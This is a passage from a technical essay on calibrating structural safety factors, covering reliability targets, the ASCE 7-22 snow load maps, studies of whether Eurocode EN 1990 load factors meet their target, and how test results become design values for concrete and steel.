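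Calibration can also tolerate errors in the assumed distributions. Suppose the true probability of failure for the old beams was a tenth of the calculated one. The target came from the same distributions, so it is wrong by the same amount. When the committee uses those distributions again to derive new factors, the two errors largely cancel, and the new beams end up about as safe as the old ones. Calibration can therefore work even if the figure of 1 in 740 is wrong, provided that the committee measures old and new designs with the same statistical models and that the new designs resemble the old.

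Acceptance of a design is evidence of its safety only if failures have had time to appear. A β of 3.0 over 50 years corresponds to about 27 failures per million members per year. Suppose engineers install 1,000 beams of a new type and watch them for five years. Even if the true failure rate is ten times the target, they should expect only 1.35 failures and have about a one in four chance of seeing none. By contrast, structural engineers had decades of experience with very large numbers of similar beams.

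Calibration also requires the technology to change slowly enough for the old record to apply to new work. The old single safety factors share this weakness because they rely on experience too. The team limited its factors to buildings and similar structures, and excluded vehicle loads on bridges and certain loads in nuclear reactors.

Finally, failures must be rare, and someone must investigate the ones that occur. The record of the 1970s is worse than the phrase "accepted practice" implies. According to NIST's history, investigations of events such as the San Fernando earthquake of 1971 and the 1978 collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof under snow and freezing rain exposed deficiencies in the codes. Galambos attributes actual failures to errors and omissions, so the collapse record also does not measure β directly.

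An obvious objection to calibration is that it preserves the waste in old codes along with their good judgment. Engineers learn from collapses that a code is too weak, but no comparable event shows them that it is too strong. To keep a β of 7.5 for the brick walls, a masonry committee would have to set φ at 0.22 under the new load factors, whereas a β of 5.0 would allow 0.41. Keeping the old β would therefore require a wall nearly twice as strong as one that is already far more reliable than any steel beam. Calibration also preserves old weaknesses. Concrete beams had a β of about 2.0 in shear and 2.8 in bending, although a sensible designer would want the higher β in shear, because shear failure comes with little warning and bending failure is usually gradual.

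The team partly answered this objection by calibrating to the middle of the range instead of reproducing every value. They suggested a β of 3.5 for shear in concrete and told the masonry committee that it could probably relax the rules for some walls. This evens out reliability between members, but it cannot show whether the middle of the range is right. That requires weighing the cost of extra strength against the losses it prevents, as JCSS does for its targets. The team considered this kind of optimisation too elaborate for a first generation of rules. Because little was known about true failure rates, staying near a level that had worked was the safer choice.

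### Snow: from one factor to a map

By 1988, the snow load factor of 1.6 no longer met the reliability target, because the models behind it had changed. *The 2020 National Snow Load Study*, by Bean, Maguire and colleagues, recounts how an engineer named Bennett rechecked the factor that year. New measurements had shown that the ratio of roof snow to ground snow varied more than the 1980 team assumed, and the standard had lowered its own ratio from 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, β fell below 3.0 in every case. Bennett found that reaching 3.0 might take a factor as high as 4.6. Bennett recommended 2.0, which would achieve a β of only 2.0, but the code kept 1.6 for three more decades.

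The standard also had a geographical problem. It took the ground snow load that a site reaches once in 50 years on average and multiplied it by 1.6 everywhere, although the 50-year load gives little information about rarer loads. In Duluth, Minnesota, the yearly maximum builds up from many snowfalls, and the worst years are not far above the usual ones. In Baltimore it comes from one or two big storms, so another storm of the same kind would add far more in proportion. Bean and colleagues compare idealised distributions of these two types. The 100-year load exceeds the 20-year load by 36% in the light-tailed distribution, which resembles Duluth's, and by 83% in the heavy-tailed distribution, which resembles Baltimore's.

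A uniform factor therefore gives too much safety in places like Duluth and too little in places like Baltimore. Earlier work in Colorado had found the old rule conservative in the mountains and unsafe on the eastern plains. O'Rourke adds in *Snow and Rain Loads in ASCE 7-22* that roofs had failed in some places where the standard underestimated the ground snow.

The 2022 edition of the standard, ASCE 7-22, drops the factor. Bean's team fitted a separate distribution of yearly maximum snow load at each of nearly 8,000 measurement sites. They then took a steel beam under a flat, heated roof and simulated the ground snow, the share of it that stays on the roof, and the strength of the beam. For each site they found the load that would bring the beam to the target β, and they interpolated between sites to make a map. The designer looks up this load and uses it with a factor of 1.0:

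φ Rn ≥ 1.2 Dn + 1.0 Sn

The target for an ordinary building is still 3.0. More important buildings have higher targets and their own maps. The standard used to multiply the snow load by 1.2 for the most important class, wherever the building stood, but the ratio between the maps now varies with the climate.

Baltimore had one of the largest changes. According to STRUCTURE magazine, its ground snow load was 25 pounds per square foot, or 40 after the factor of 1.6, and is now 60. For a roof there that weighs 15 pounds per square foot, the factored load was 1.2 × 15 + 0.7 × 40 = 46, where 0.7 converts ground snow to roof snow. It is now 1.2 × 15 + 0.7 × 60 = 60, an increase of 30%. The magazine puts the effect on the total cost of a snow-sensitive metal building at about 1%, and notes that Baltimore County already required a higher load than the national one.

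Loads may fall in cities with regular heavy snow, such as Minneapolis. The magazine gives the average ratio of new to old factored roof loads as 1.05, while O'Rourke gives 1.12 for 65 locations, with most ratios between 0.91 and 1.30. So the change mostly moves strength from some places to others, with a modest increase overall. The new maps also cut by about 90% the areas where engineers had to do their own snow study. Showalter and Adams (2025) report in *ASCE 7-22 Flat Roof Snow Load Versus Minimum Snow Load* that the 2024 International Building Code, the model for many local codes, uses the new maps. Oregon has adopted them in its 2025 code in place of its own map.

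Designers work much as before, with a fixed number set by a committee, but the committee now has a harder time justifying that number by experience. Bean's team kept the target of 3.0 but replaced the 1980 models of steel strength, ground snow and roof snow, so errors in the old target no longer cancel against errors in the new loads. The loads also depend on events far outside the record. A β of 3.0 corresponds to one failure in roughly 37,000 years at a given building, and many stations have less than 50 years of data.

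At such distances, the result depends almost entirely on the distribution's shape parameter, which controls how quickly the tail thins out and is hard to estimate from short records. Bean's team averaged it across neighbouring stations. Britto and Bean (2026), in *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation*, instead restrict it to between −0.1 and 0.23, a range taken from studies of extreme rain and snowfall, and use local data to estimate it within those limits. In simulations this reduced the error, especially for short records, and they have applied the method to 9,715 stations. This makes the loads steadier, but the design load for a station with 30 winters of data now depends partly on a judgement about how snow behaves elsewhere.

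## The Eurocode revision of 2023: testing whether the factors meet their target

The second-generation EN 1990 kept the load factors of 1.35 and 1.5. Because these came mainly from experience, it was far from certain that they delivered the recommended β of 3.8. Several groups of engineers have tested this, some before and some after CEN's vote in January 2023. Each group takes a large set of members that barely pass the code's check, assigns distributions to the strengths and loads, and calculates β for every member. The groups' average β values fall on both sides of 3.8, and β varies considerably within each set.

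### Three formulas for adding loads

The result depends partly on how a country adds loads together, since EN 1990 offers three formulas. The simple formula, for a permanent load G and a variable load Q, is

1.35 G + 1.5 Q

The paired formula takes the larger of two totals, each of which reduces one of the loads:

1.35 G + 1.5 ψ Q

1.15 G + 1.5 Q

Here ψ is 0.7 for most imposed loads, 0.6 for wind and 0.5 for snow. The reasoning is that the permanent and variable loads are unlikely to reach their worst values together. Another option, the reduced pair, drops the variable load from the first total, leaving only 1.35 G.

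For the steel tie with 100 kN of permanent load and 60 kN of imposed load, the simple formula gives a design load effect of 225 kN. The paired formula and the reduced pair both give 205 kN, so the tie needs 9% less steel. Their results differ only when permanent load dominates. If the tie carries 140 kN of permanent load and 20 kN of imposed load, the simple formula gives 219 kN, the paired formula 210 kN and the reduced pair 191 kN.

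*Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* (Croce, Formichi and Landi, 2022) reports which formula each of 24 countries chose. Thirteen used the simple formula, five used the paired one, and one used the reduced pair. The other five let the designer choose between the simple and paired formulas.

Supporters of the paired formula argue that it makes β depend less on the mix of loads. Croce and colleagues answer that a heavy structure needs its extra margin because permanent load acts on it every day, while a light structure is at risk only during occasional peaks. This answer has two weaknesses. A 50-year β already counts each failure once, however long the dangerous period lasts, and a heavy structure that has stood for a year has already come through most of its risk. Their objection to the reduced pair is stronger. They see only economic arguments for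 it, and they calculate a large loss of reliability where permanent load governs.

### 810 designs

The 2023 paper by Köhler and colleagues, which also supplied the material statistics given earlier, is the broadest published test of the new standard. It covers 810 design equations representing nine combinations of material and failure mode, including beams, masonry and two kinds of foundation. The equations combine permanent load with wind, snow or imposed load in varying proportions. The average gives more weight to common cases, with 40% for concrete beams and 17% for steel beams.

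| Formula | Average β over 50 years | Equivalent failure probability | Standard deviation of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.74 | 9 in 100,000 | 0.46 |
| Paired | 3.51 | 22 in 100,000 | 0.39 |
| Reduced pair | 3.48 | 25 in 100,000 | 0.37 |

The simple formula comes close to 3.8 on average. The other two fall short by about 0.3, which roughly triples the calculated probability of failure. They give more even results, but mainly because they remove margin from heavy members, and they add none to light ones.

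Under the simple formula, β for individual designs ranges from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 300,000. The weakest designs contribute most of the failures, so the average probability of failure is higher than the average β suggests. If β follows a bell curve with a mean of 3.74 and a standard deviation of 0.46, the calculated average probability of failure is about 34 in 100,000. That is almost five times the 7 in 100,000 that the target implies, even though the mean β is within 2% of the target.

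### One factor for wind, snow and people

Much of the spread comes from using the same factor of 1.5 for all variable loads. The characteristic values that it multiplies are not equally cautious. The statistics of Köhler and colleagues make it possible to compare each design load with the mean of the largest load in 50 years:

| Load | Coefficient of variation, including model error | Characteristic load / mean | Design load / mean with factor 1.5 | Optimized factor | Design load / mean with optimized factor |
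|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed | 0.28 | 1.35 | 2.03 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Wind | 0.30 | 1.12 | 1.68 | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 1.01 | 1.52 | 2.35 | 2.38 |

Snow is the most uncertain of the three and has the smallest margin. Its characteristic value is about equal to the mean 50-year maximum, so nearly all of its margin must come from the partial factor. For imposed load, the characteristic value is already 35% above the mean without the partial factor.

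The factor for permanent load has the opposite problem. Febelcem, the Belgian cement industry's federation, used the design-value method to calculate what it should be. A coefficient of variation of 0.10 gives 1.33, almost exactly the code's value of 1.35. A coefficient of 0.05, which is more typical of a structure's own weight, gives 1.19. The code's factor therefore gives heavy concrete structures more margin than they need for β = 3.8, while light roofs under snow get too little.

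To find better factors, Köhler and colleagues minimised

Σ w (β − 3.8)²

where w is the weight of each design. The US team of 1980 had minimised errors in strength instead. The new calculation left the strength factors alone and gave 1.19 for permanent load, 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for imposed load. As the table shows, these put all three variable design loads at a little over twice the mean. The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24, and most of the remaining scatter was between materials, which load factors can't correct. If the average β is now 3.8, the same bell-curve estimate gives about 11 failures in 100,000 instead of 34.

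The steel tie with 60 kN of imposed load would be 4% smaller under these factors. If the 60 kN were snow, the tie would have to be 16% bigger. For a light roof member with 40 kN of permanent load and 120 kN of snow, the design load effect would rise 41%, from 234 to 330 kN.

In an earlier Dutch study, *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* (2018), Meinen and Steenbergen recommended a milder change in the same direction. They proposed a lower factor for the self-weight of materials that vary little, slightly higher factors for wind and snow, and a switch from a 50-year to a one-year reference period. They found that none of these changes would require the material committees to recalibrate their codes.

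National choices add to the spread. The β range of 2.9 to 6.8 comes from *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, a JRC study in which Markova, Sousa and colleagues checked beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls under the rules of 20 countries. For the most common types of floor, members matched the recommended reliability. The shortfalls that worried them were in places where crowds gather: composite members in theatres and concert halls, steel members in concert halls, and timber members in theatres, concert halls and sports facilities. The paired formula made these shortfalls worse, particularly for timber. The pattern is awkward because the system is supposed to give more reliability where a collapse would kill more people.

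### Averages on both sides of the target

Other studies of the same factors also find averages above 3.8. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2023), in *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes*, got 3.82 for the simple formula. When they allowed for caution in the official snow and wind maps, the average rose to between 3.90 and 3.98. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) also reports averages that generally exceed the target, but the results vary widely and a non-negligible share of designs fall below it.

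Part of the disagreement comes from the load maps, on which national authorities often set loads higher than the weather records require. In Germany, the characteristic loads that Formichi and colleagues derived from measurements averaged 71% of the mapped load for snow and 83% for wind pressure. A designer who uses the map therefore applies an extra margin, which a reliability calculation misses if it treats the mapped load as the true 50-year load. In their 2025 paper, Formichi and colleagues conclude that the code meets its target once the calculation includes this margin, and that ignoring it makes an unjustified increase in the factors appear necessary.

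Even without the maps, the studies use different inputs. Köhler and colleagues assume that the characteristic strength of reinforcing steel is 93% of the mean. Formichi and colleagues use 85%, because tests on a common Italian grade gave a mean of 528 N/mm² against a specified 450. The average bar in their study is therefore 9% stronger relative to its specification than in Köhler's. For a beam whose strength and load have a combined coefficient of variation of 0.2, that 9% raises β by 0.4 under the lognormal formula. Concrete beams make up almost half of Formichi's sample, so the steel assumption could raise the average β by about 0.2. This is more than the gap between 3.74 and 3.82, so other differences must partly offset it. One may be the larger scatter that Formichi and colleagues give to imposed load.

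The assumptions for structural steel differ even more. Köhler and colleagues assume that the average steel beam is 39% stronger than its characteristic resistance. In the first stages of their 2022 study, Croce and colleagues assumed that average steel is only 13% stronger than its characteristic strength. By the same formula, that difference changes β by about one. Croce and colleagues also calculated β for the same two-storey steel frame under three different distributions of wind speed. The heavy-tailed distribution gave much lower values than the other two.

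Engineers call a reserve like the one in the snow maps hidden safety. According to Straub and Teichgräber's *Thinking About Hidden Safety When Assessing Existing Structures*, it arises because codes use simple models for convenience, and committees compensate for the models' greater uncertainty by choosing cautious inputs. The reserve disappears when someone improves the model. If Germany replaced its snow map with one that matched the measurements, snow loads would fall by 29% on average, and the factor would have to rise from 1.5 to 2.1 to keep design loads the same. Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2021) therefore propose adjusting the safety factors whenever designers move to a more advanced model, so that greater precision does not reduce safety.

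Simple models can also err on the unsafe side. *Probability based calibration of pressure coefficients* reports that the wind factor should be about 1.5 if the designer measures pressures on a model in a wind tunnel, but about 1.8 if the pressure coefficients come mainly from codes. An analyst who accounted only for how conservative the wind maps are would therefore overestimate β.

### Why the factors stayed at 1.35 and 1.5

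The JRC published its background report on the revision in November 2024, with Köhler and Sørensen as well as Croce among its authors. The report gives the same optimized factors, with the one for permanent load rounded to 1.20, and a simpler option of 1.20 for permanent load and 1.75 for all variable loads. But it calls the existing values a good and acceptable compromise. In his slides, Formichi quotes the report's three reasons for caution: the theory is open to question, the track record shows no urgent need for change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching.

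The doubts about the theory have good support. Formichi and colleagues found that the optimum is nearly flat, so small changes in the assumed distributions can change the best factors a lot. Their best snow factor is 2.52 if they ignore the caution in the maps and 1.80 if they deduct it in full. With the second set of factors, the light roof member's design load effect would rise by 11% instead of 41%. They also found that if the permanent factor stays at 1.35, the best single factor for variable loads is between 1.47 and 1.57, so the present pair is close to the best of its kind.

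Yet doubts about the models also weaken the claim that existing designs meet β = 3.8, because that claim rests on the same kind of calculation. The direction of the proposed change is more certain than its size. Köhler and colleagues, Formichi and colleagues, and Meinen and Steenbergen all conclude that permanent load needs a lower factor and that wind and snow need higher ones. The theory is too weak to justify a factor of exactly 2.35 for snow, but it gives some reason to think that snow and office furniture should have different factors.

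The argument from the track record is weaker. Köhler and colleagues write that engineers have used the first Eurocodes for about 20 years, with different formulas in different countries, and that no one has reported higher failure rates as a result. The absence of such reports is much weaker evidence than a count of failures would be. If a country had built 10 million members at a steady rate over those 20 years, and the calculated probabilities were real frequencies, about 145 members would have failed in that time at β = 3.8 and about 450 at the paired formula's 3.51. A good register would show that difference, but only if investigators separated overloaded members from badly designed or badly built ones. The record is least informative about snow, where the calculated shortfall is largest, because after 20 winters about two-thirds of sites have still not had their 50-year snow load.

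Recalibrating the factors would make light steel and timber roofs in snowy regions cost more, while many heavy concrete structures would need less material. The tie with 140 kN of permanent load and 20 kN of imposed load would shrink by 9%. Köhler and colleagues consider the present scatter in safety levels a waste of resources and a major obstacle to sustainable building, because recalibration could reduce it without lowering average safety. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, puts the European Union's use of building materials at 1,200 to 1,400 million tonnes a year, so a 1% saving would be at least 12 million tonnes a year.

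These reasons justify not adopting the optimized factors as they stand, but they don't justify treating all variable loads alike. A smaller step, such as the one Meinen and Steenbergen proposed, would have been easier to defend than either. Countries can still take that step in their national annexes. Site-by-site snow loads like those on the new US maps would remove the need for a national factor, but they require good local records.

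### What β measures

All these audits compare a calculated β with 3.8, although β values are notional. Croce and colleagues call β a relative measure of safety that depends strongly on the starting assumptions. If so, 3.74 and 3.82 can both be correct results for the same code. Köhler and colleagues accept much of this. They advise against reading too much into the gap between their averages and the target, and put more trust in the scatter, which is less sensitive to the assumptions.

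Even comparisons of scatter need care because, as Croce and colleagues point out, the strength formulas for different materials often contain extra safety that the codes do not declare. Comparing two steel beams under different loads is therefore more reliable than comparing a steel beam with a masonry wall. The evidence that snow has too little margin compared with imposed load comes from comparing different loads on the same material, whereas the range from 2.9 to 6.8 in the JRC study comes partly from comparing different materials.

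The philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson make a more basic criticism in *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011), which is that any calculation of β leaves out some of what safety factors are for. Engineers can measure how much loads and materials vary, but they have no comparable data on mistakes in their theories, unforeseen failure mechanisms or human error. A safety factor gives some protection against these too, whereas a probability calculation tends to omit them. If a committee trims its factors until the calculated β is exactly 3.8, it may remove protection against risks that the calculation omitted.

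Code writers themselves sometimes argue this way. Formichi and colleagues doubt that designers would accept the factor of 1.10 that their optimization gave for permanent load, because it could not cover even small errors in the assumed weights. That value was the lowest their search allowed, so the unrestricted optimum may be lower. The US team of 1980 had similar doubts about its optimum of 1.1.

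Reliability theorists answer that their models already include a good deal of ignorance. The coefficient of variation of 0.14 for error in the concrete compression formula, for example, allows for the formula's known imperfection. And if probabilities are degrees of belief, as JCSS holds, engineers can assign them to things they have never counted. Teichgräber adds that every model describes only part of reality and simplifies even that part, so a model can be useful without being true. Köhler's lecture notes describe design as a decision problem and codes as an expression of what society will pay for safety. On this view, an unquantified margin still costs money and uses material, and a committee still chooses the margin's size even if it declines to calculate it.

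The British safety factor for reinforcing steel is an example of how such margins are set. Teichgräber recounts that it was 2.0 in the early 20th century. In 1939, when steel was short, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. After the war, engineers considered the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both. They learned only because of the shortage that the old factor held more margin than they wanted.

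The Eurocode's intended treatment of human error conflicts with Doorn and Hansson's view. According to a note in the new standard, quoted in Formichi's slides, the standard makes no allowance for gross human errors and leaves them to checking and inspection. In practice, a margin can cover a loss of strength whatever its cause. The steel tie has an overall margin of 1.41, so it could still carry its characteristic loads if a mistake or an unknown mechanism reduced its strength by a quarter, but not if it lost a third.

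## Concrete and steel test results: the values a designer may supply

The committee fixes the factors but not every number they multiply or divide. Designers can supply some of those numbers themselves, for example by testing a new type of bracket or commissioning a wind-tunnel study. Codes therefore need rules for turning test results into values for the calculation. A careless or dishonest test can remove as much margin as a lower factor would.

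### What the code prescribes and what designers can measure

Most loads come from tables and maps. The designer of an office looks up the imposed load for offices and the snow load for the site, and normally can't replace either value with their own measurements, such as a survey of the client's furniture for the imposed load. Wind is the main exception, because a test on a model of the building can replace the code's general pressure coefficients. Designers have more freedom with resistance, because they can measure the strength of a material, the dimensions of a finished member, or the load at which a whole component fails.

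The rules for taking design values from tests are in Annex D of CEN's 2002 standard. The 2026 edition from BSI keeps an annex on the same subject, and each country decides whether to use it. CEN separates tests that supply a number for design, such as loading a bracket until it breaks, from acceptance tests, such as crushing cubes of the delivered concrete. Acceptance tests happen after the design is finished, so the designer has to assume a cautious value and rely on those tests to confirm it.

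Before testing to obtain a design value, the engineer agrees a plan with the testing organisation. The plan states how they will choose and load the specimens and what result they expect. If a specimen breaks at an unexpected load or in an unexpected way, CEN asks for an explanation, which may require more tests. The result holds only for the specification and type of loading tested. Tests under Annex D supply values for use within the prescribed rules, though tests can also help to get a tall building approved outside those rules.

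### From the mixer to the calculation

In ordinary concrete design, the designer picks a strength class, such as C30/37, and never sees a test result. C30/37 means a characteristic strength of 30 N/mm² measured on standard cylinders or 37 N/mm² measured on cubes. Dividing 30 by the partial factor of 1.5 gives a design strength of 20 N/mm², so the concrete in a column 300 millimetres square contributes 1,800 kN of resistance.

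The producer must then deliver concrete of that class. Staff take samples during production, cast them into cylinders or cubes and keep them in standard conditions. A laboratory crushes them, normally after 28 days, and vouches for the individual results. The producer compares these results with the conformity criteria in the European concrete standard, EN 206, and declares that the concrete meets its class. Where the contract or national rules require it, an independent body inspects the plant and certifies its production control. The contractor is responsible for placing and curing the concrete on site.

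Bakeer and Jäger (2025), in *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, treat conformity testing as a filter that removes some of the bad batches. How many it removes depends on the acceptance rule. Suppose a buyer of class C30/37 accepts a mix if three cylinders average at least 34 N/mm², and results for any mix have a standard deviation of 4 N/mm². A mix with a mean of 36.6 just meets its class, since 5% of its cylinders fall below 30, and it passes 87% of the time. A poor mix with a mean of 33 has 23% of its cylinders below 30, yet it passes one time in three. A mix with a mean of 30 passes 4% of the time.

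These figures hold only if the three results are independent. If all three cylinders come from one truckload and are practically identical, they count as a single result, and the mix with a mean of 30 passes 16% of the time. Bakeer and Jäger warn that ignoring such correlation makes a test plan look stricter than it is.

Concrete producers aim above the specified grade to avoid rejected batches. Salehi (2019), in *Analysis of partial safety factor method based on reliability analysis*, fitted distributions to cube tests from government building projects in Hong Kong, for concrete of grades 20, 30 and 40. In these distributions, 95% of cubes exceeded about 25, 37 and 45 N/mm² respectively, so the concrete was 13 to 25% stronger than its grade required. A designer who works from the grade does not count this extra strength, which is another example of hidden safety.

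However, workers compact concrete differently in a column than in a test cylinder or cube, and it cures in different weather. In *Probabilistic Models for Resistance Variables in fib Model Code 2020*, Sýkora, Botte and colleagues (2022) put the strength at the top of a column at 95% of the specimens' strength on average, while at the bottom it may be 105%. They give this ratio a coefficient of variation of 0.12, compared with 0.10 for the specimens, so the difference between specimen and structure adds more uncertainty than the scatter measured in the laboratory.

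### The penalty for few tests

When test results do supply the characteristic value, Annex D calculates it as

characteristic value = mean × (1 − k × coefficient of variation)

With unlimited results, k would be 1.64, which gives the strength that 95% of specimens exceed. k increases as the number of results falls. The table shows CEN's values for k and the characteristic strength they give for a concrete with a mean strength of 40 N/mm² and a coefficient of variation of 0.10.

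| Number of tests | k, scatter known beforehand | Characteristic strength | k, scatter not known | Characteristic strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.89 | 32.4 | 3.37 | 26.5 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 32.8 | 2.33 | 30.7 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 33.1 | 1.92 | 32.3 |
| 20 | 1.68 | 33.3 | 1.76 | 33.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.64 | 33.4 | 1.64 | 33.4 |

An engineer who raises the number of tests from 5 to 20 and finds the same mean and scatter can therefore use a characteristic strength of 33.0 instead of 30.7, or 7% more. The partial factor stays at 1.5, so the design strength rises from 20.5 to 22.0.

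The penalty has two causes. The mean of a few results may differ from the true mean, so k is multiplied by √(1 + 1/n) for n tests. If the scatter is estimated from the same few results, it may be wrong too, so a larger number from Student's t-distribution, the standard correction for small samples, replaces 1.64. For five tests this number is 2.13, which gives k = 2.13 × √1.2 = 2.33. The second effect is much larger, so an engineer who knows the scatter from earlier production loses little by running only five tests.

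CEN therefore often prefers engineers to assume a cautious upper value for the scatter and treat it as known. If they estimate it from the sample, they must not use a coefficient of variation below 0.10. Five results can lie close together by chance. If the true coefficient is 0.10, a sample of five will give 0.05 or less about 9% of the time.

Salehi concludes from calculations and the Hong Kong tests that ten tests are enough and more would waste time and money, because further tests hardly change the resulting factor. This is reasonable for concrete with little scatter, where going from 10 tests to 20 raises the characteristic strength by only 2%. But it applies only to sampling error. Even a hundred test results from one good week won't show how the plant performs in winter. CEN likewise requires the results to come from an identified and sufficiently homogeneous population.

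Under Annex D, engineers can also estimate the design value directly, without first finding the characteristic value. The formula is the same, but k is much larger because only about 1 specimen in 850 falls below the design value. When the scatter is unknown, k is 7.85 for five tests, 4.51 for ten and 3.64 for twenty. For the same concrete, these give design strengths of 8.6, 22.0 and 25.4 N/mm², compared with 27.8 for unlimited tests.

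If scatter in this material were the only uncertainty, the design-value method would give a partial factor of 1.20. The ordinary route would then give 30.7/1.20 = 25.6 N/mm² from the same five tests, three times the direct estimate. Five results contain some information about the weakest 1 in 20 specimens but almost none about the weakest 1 in 850. The fixed factor uses the committee's knowledge of many similar materials to get from the first strength to the second. CEN prefers the ordinary route when the tests are similar enough to the factor's usual field of use.

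### Testing a new component

Engineers can get a characteristic value from a single test if they have a formula for that family of components that earlier tests have validated, and an upper limit on the formula's scatter. If the coefficient of variation is at most 0.11, CEN sets the characteristic value at 70% of the single result, or at 80% of the mean of two or three results that lie close together. A bracket that breaks at 50 kN in a single test would then have a characteristic resistance of 35 kN, or 30 kN if the coefficient were 0.17.

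Engineers check a new design formula by comparing its predictions with many test results. They measure the dimensions and material strength of each specimen, put them into the formula and plot predicted against actual resistance. The slope of the best-fitting line shows whether the formula is too cautious on average, and the scatter around the line gives the coefficient of variation of the formula's error. Salehi did this with 129 tests of unreinforced masonry walls under sideways load. Two versions of the German rules gave slopes of 1.14 and 1.23, so the walls were on average 14% and 23% stronger than the rules predicted.

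Some of the tests behind steel rules are computer simulations. Taras points out that even an accurate simulation can differ from reality, so the analyst must add the error between simulations and physical tests to the scatter. He allows an exception for established cases, such as column buckling, where analysts use agreed assumptions that give conservative strength estimates.

### Earning a lower factor

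Under Annex D, good test results raise the characteristic value and the factor stays the same. The new Eurocode for concrete, EN 1992-1-1:2023, goes further and lets the designer adjust the factor itself. The formula in its Annex A is

partial factor = exp(0.8 × 3.8 × V) / bias

V is the coefficient of variation of the resistance from all causes combined. The bias is the ratio of the mean resistance to the value calculated from characteristic strengths and nominal dimensions. The sensitivity factor and target β have their usual values of 0.8 and 3.8. With a bias of 1.1, reducing V from 0.15 to 0.10 lowers the partial factor from 1.43 to 1.23.

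The standard factors come from the same formula. For shear in members without shear reinforcement, Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete*, list the code's inputs as a V of 0.137 and a bias of 1.085, which give the standard factor of 1.4. For a short column in compression, Sýkora and colleagues supply these inputs:

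| Source of uncertainty | Bias | Coefficient of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of standard specimens | 1.18 | 0.10 | 32% |
| Difference between specimen and structure | 0.95 | 0.12 | 47% |
| Area of the column | 1.00 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Error in the formula | 1.02 | 0.07 | 16% |
| Combined | 1.14 | 0.176 | 100% |

The combined values give a factor of 1.49, close to the standard 1.5. They also account for the large error of 0.14 that Köhler and colleagues assigned to the concrete formula. Combining 0.12 and 0.07 gives 0.14, so most of that error seems to come from the difference between specimen and structure.

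This table helps identify which measurements are worth paying for. Suppose a producer makes concrete more consistent, cutting the variation between specimens from 0.10 to 0.06. V falls from 0.176 to 0.157, but the factor stays at about 1.5 because the bias also falls. The bias falls because the characteristic strength of consistent concrete is closer to its mean. The producer still benefits, since the characteristic strength rises by about 7% for the same mean. Reducing the factor as well would count the same improvement twice.

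By contrast, drilling cores out of the finished structure removes the largest item in the table. If the strength of the cores varies by 0.10 and engineers also measure the column, the formula gives a factor of about 1.2. Engineers can drill cores only once the concrete is in place, so this mainly helps with existing buildings. Sýkora and colleagues find that the requirements for existing structures may fall by about 25% under the draft international model code, partly because the code also accepts a lower target reliability for them.

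Placing the reinforcement more accurately also allows a lower factor for reinforcing steel. Halving the assumed error in position lowers it from 1.15 to about 1.08. In a slab where the bars lie 200 millimetres below the opposite face, a one-centimetre error in their position changes the bending strength by about 5%. The same error has much less effect in a deep beam.

However, a designer who uses 1.08 is relying on construction work that nobody has done yet. Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers advises designers to ask the contractor what quality control they can achieve, agree on maximum deviations, include these in the design and then monitor the work. It adds that the saving may be small or zero where stiffness or minimum reinforcement, rather than strength, governs the design. If the contractor misses the agreed tolerance, the structure has a smaller margin than one designed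 with the ordinary factor would have had with the same mistake.

The benefit of quality control also depends on what is controlled. For a masonry wall, Bakeer and Jäger calculated that better control of the masonry units and workmanship could lower the factor from 1.5 to 1.38 and save about 8% of the material. Better control of the mortar made little difference in their calculation.

Feiri and colleagues compared Annex A's formula with more exact methods in two invented examples, each with a resistance that is the product of three variables and a partial factor of 1.6. In the first example, the formula gave a β of 4.29 and simulation gave 3.57, which means the simulated failure probability was about 20 times higher than the formula implied. In the second, the formula gave 4.98 and simulation gave 4.56, a failure probability about 8 times higher. They conclude that the formula may lead to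 unsafe designs and suits preliminary studies best, because its simplifications work only for resistances that are simple products with little scatter.

Part of the gap probably also arises because Feiri and colleagues gave the variables normal distributions, whereas the exponential in the formula corresponds to a lognormal one, which has a thinner lower tail. With a V of 0.15, the design value is 63% of the mean under a lognormal distribution but 54% under a normal one. The results therefore depend heavily on the type of distribution, which Annex A does not specify, although it gives means and coefficients of variation, so the examples do not show that factors from Annex A are generally too low. The results are also sensitive to the inputs, as in the second example, where raising the variation of the most important variable from 0.06 to 0.15 lowered β from about 5 to about 3.

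### What the steel buyer can't check

The factor of 1.0 for structural steel depends on real steel being stronger than its guaranteed minimum. Taras cites a database of steel producers' records in which the mean yield strength is 25% above the minimum for steel guaranteed at 235 N/mm², 20% above for 355 N/mm² and 15% above for 460 N/mm².

The guarantee does not cover these margins. If the mean strength is 20% above the minimum and the coefficient of variation is 0.05, all but about 1 piece in 850 will exceed 361 N/mm², slightly more than the 355 N/mm² the designer assumes. If the mean were only 10% above the minimum, about 97% of the steel would still exceed 355 N/mm², but the strength that all but 1 piece in 850 exceed would drop to 331 N/mm², 7% too low. Taras reports that some factors might have to rise by about 10% if steel does not match the assumed statistics.

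The new steel Eurocode lists these statistics in an annex, and a separate technical specification explains how to check steel against them. But BSI's *Statistical verification of partial factors for buildings* states that the specification can be used "for neither product ordering nor certification". So a buyer can demand steel that meets the guaranteed minimum but can't use the specification to demand the distribution on which the factor of 1.0 depends. The factor therefore relies on mills continuing to produce steel as they have.

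### Altered test data in Japan

The Eurocode's rules also assume that products comply with their standards. For test results, this means that the specimens represent what builders will install, the reports include the bad results, and production does not change afterwards. Specimens can be unrepresentative without anyone being dishonest, as in tests of welded steel joints before the Northridge earthquake of 1994. In Japan, a manufacturer altered its test results.

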